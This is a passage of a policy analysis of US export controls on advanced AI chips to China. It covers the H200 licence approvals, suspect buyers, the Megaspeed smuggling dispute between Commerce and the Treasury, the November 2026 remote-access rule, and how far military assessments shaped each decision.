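The assessment of diversion risk looks more worrying. Every application from Nvidia and AMD rated the risk as "low", according to the committee, so the sellers appear to have been assessing their own customers. Nvidia's applications named two companies, Maginfra and New Matrix, as possible installers of data-centre equipment. The New York Times later found that both had empty offices and connections to sanctioned companies, and Mast calls them "fake companies". Forkast, citing Reuters, lists Maginfra among the companies cleared for H200s. Empty offices do not prove smuggling, but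 BIS staff could have visited them before approving a sale.

A BIS spokesperson replied that the January rule sets "significant additional national security-related requirements" and that several agencies take part in the decisions. The spokesperson did not say what the agencies had concluded about any buyer. Nvidia said that the approvals came with "strict conditions and limited volumes", that its shipments were legal, and that it had since stopped shipping H200s to China.

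### How few of the chips arrived

Nvidia is right that its H200 shipments to China were small. Reuters found no deliveries by May 2026. In July, Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Reuters has since reported that several large Chinese internet companies received about 10,000 H200s each.

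In November, Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of sales in China. At $27,000 a chip, that would be about 89,000 chips, or a tenth of the number that BIS had approved by May.

Much of the restriction on H200 sales came from China's government. Each company's American licence is thought to have let it buy up to 100,000 chips, but China issued import licences case by case and required most of the chips to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Few of those chips could legally go anywhere outside the mainland, except perhaps Hong Kong, because BIS kept its presumption of denial for exports to Chinese companies' sites in other countries.

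An H200 has the same arithmetic speed as an H100, so the approved chips would have added nearly a third to the 2.8 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk estimated for all of China. The 89,000 chips add about 3 per cent. The larger figure is the right one for judging the American decision, because Washington could not count on Beijing to refuse the chips, while the smaller one is right for judging how much the PLA could have gained so far.

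### Megaspeed and the missing listing

The licence data cover sales that the government knew about and allowed. They don't include smuggled chips, and American officials are investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, was involved in smuggling.

*Scoop*, an Axios report by Curi and Caputo (2026), describes a year in which Commerce did nothing about the company. White House and intelligence officials had pressed the department to act since autumn 2025. In May 2026 Lutnick received a memo on the matter, overseen by Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and national security adviser. Kessler, who runs BIS, reportedly answered warnings at meetings by saying "That's a decision for the secretary." The report's sources say that Lutnick spent the year "undoing" other officials' efforts because he feared escalating the trade war with China.

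According to the same sources, Bessent asked Lutnick at a White House meeting on 5 November why Megaspeed was not on the Entity List, and Lutnick said he would look into it. Commerce denies the conversation took place. Much of the story comes from unnamed people, and Bessent and Lutnick have been rivals since both wanted to run the Treasury. But Curi and Caputo also found in the public Federal Register that Commerce had added no companies to the Entity List for more than a year.

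Bessent made the main accusation publicly a week later. He told CNBC that the Treasury, the Pentagon, the State Department and the US Trade Representative had wanted to list Megaspeed for months, "but Commerce has the pen" (Lotz (2026), in *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick*).

This is puzzling because a majority of the End-User Review Committee can add a company over Commerce's objection, and a formal proposal normally requires a vote within 30 days. If the Treasury took part, the Treasury, State and Defense had three of the five votes. Without the Treasury, State and Defense had two of the four votes and would have needed the Energy Department's support, and Bessent did not mention that department. Perhaps nobody made a formal proposal, because an official who expects the commerce secretary to resist may prefer to argue in private.

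A shortage of staff can't explain the delay, because the memo about Megaspeed had already reached Lutnick. In January 2026 Congress was moving to give BIS $235 million, and more money may well help the bureau find smugglers.

Commerce had evidently blacklisted the company by early December, since lawmakers want to know why the department took so long (Mollman, 2026, *Howard Lutnick's Nvidia testimony*). Lutnick is due to testify before the Senate Banking Committee on 17 December. Senator Tom Cotton, who chairs the Intelligence Committee, said something had gone "badly wrong" inside Commerce. The White House said President Trump had complete confidence in Lutnick.

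### The rule on rented compute, November 2026

The rule on rented compute took effect on 19 November. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) says the rule is meant to make it harder for companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries to train advanced AI models on American chips in foreign data centres. The rule's summary refers to national security threats in general and does not mention the PLA.

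An H200 has the same TPP as an H100, so the threshold of 12 million TPP equals about 760 H200s, which would cost roughly $20 million at $27,000 each. A data centre using Nvidia's newer B300 would reach the threshold with about 215 chips.

The threshold still allows a customer to train a model that was among China's best in 2024, but probably not to keep up with the leading models of 2026. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, which have the same arithmetic speed as H200s. On 760 H200s, the run would take about five months.

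The rule counts linked data centres together, which makes sense for this aim. A company that rents 700 chips at each of ten unconnected sites could run existing models on all 7,000, but it could not easily train one large model across them. The rule does much less about small military jobs. The PLA's Joint Logistics Support Force, for example, agreed to buy chip time inside China that would pay for only about 160 chips for a year, far below the threshold. (Other controls on military users may still apply to smaller rentals.)

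Trade also affected this rule. BIS exempted the systems that online shops and social media companies use to recommend products and videos, on the grounds that they do not pose the same threat. The software may not, but a company can use the same chips to train a language model, and the supplier has to notice if it does. BIS also began to require licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion, but it exempted US-headquartered companies that meet reporting requirements.

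Morrison Foerster says data centres that already rented more than the limit to Chinese companies got 90 days to obtain a licence, so they have until about 17 February 2027.

The Bureau of Industry and Security announced that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. This is a remarkable thing for a bureau to announce about its own regulation, and it supports Bessent's account of a Commerce Department that did not want to act. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal over Jensen Huang's relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. (Huang stepped down as Nvidia's chief executive that month, according to ABC News, although Mollman still gives him that title in December.)

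The announcement came only about a week after Huang's admission. Officials could hardly have written such a technical rule that quickly, so they had probably drafted most of it earlier and used the scandal to get it past Commerce. The renting was already known, since Zakaria had estimated early in the year that Chinese companies rented the equivalent of about a million H100s abroad.

On 20 November Bessent said that the sale of older Nvidia chips to China needed no further limits. "The proper chip restrictions are in place," he told CNBC, "and the remote access has been curtailed." The remote access rule had taken effect only the day before, and existing data centres still had three months to apply for licences, so it was too early to know how much the rule had curtailed access. Bessent's department had also directed the rule, so he had an interest in presenting it as effective.

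A week earlier, Bessent had said that President Trump wanted China to receive no Nvidia chips "above H100s" (Inquisitr's *Scott Bessent blames Commerce for not blacklisting Megaspeed* (2026)). The H200 is no faster than the H100 at arithmetic, but it has 141 gigabytes of memory to the H100's 80. Bessent's two statements are consistent if he meant arithmetic speed, but memory matters a great deal to an army that wants to run large models.

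### Which decisions followed the military evidence

| Decision | What had changed shortly before | Role of the military assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Phytium and supercomputing centres, 2021 | Evidence of processors in a hypersonic laboratory became public | Led |
| Country-wide controls, 2022 | The White House adopted the aim of the largest possible lead | Led on supercomputers, partly a justification on AI chips |
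| H20 restricted, April 2025 | Nothing public about the PLA | Given as the reason, with little evidence |
| H20 released, July 2025 | Trade talks with China | Outweighed |
| H200 allowed, December 2025 | President Trump accepted a share of the revenue | Outweighed |
| Rented compute, November 2026 | The Nvidia scandal | Shaped the rule, but did not decide when it came |

The two judgements marked "outweighed" are the most secure, because the policy moved against the public evidence about the PLA. For the H200, the White House reportedly had a rival assessment, which estimated that Huawei could make a few million comparable chips in 2026. That estimate may have persuaded some officials that withholding Nvidia's chips would achieve little, but President Trump himself spoke about the revenue, so it probably served mainly as a justification.

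The judgement on the 2022 rule is the least certain. Officials who had read secret reports about the PLA's use of AI may have had a stronger military case than the preamble gives. Also, someone who believes that every Chinese AI company helps the PLA would see no difference between pursuing a military aim and seeking the largest possible lead.

The Megaspeed case suggests that trade talks with Beijing, as well as the sales at stake, can affect whether an assessment prevails. With Phytium, where an assessment did prevail, the decision was narrow and few sales were at stake. Listing Megaspeed, a single Singapore company, would have cost Nvidia a customer worth billions of dollars over several years, but far less than a country-wide ban, and the intelligence about it was specific enough for the secretary of state to oversee a memo. If the officials who spoke to Axios are right, Commerce held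 back mainly because it did not want to anger Beijing during the trade talks, which had also helped to release the H20.
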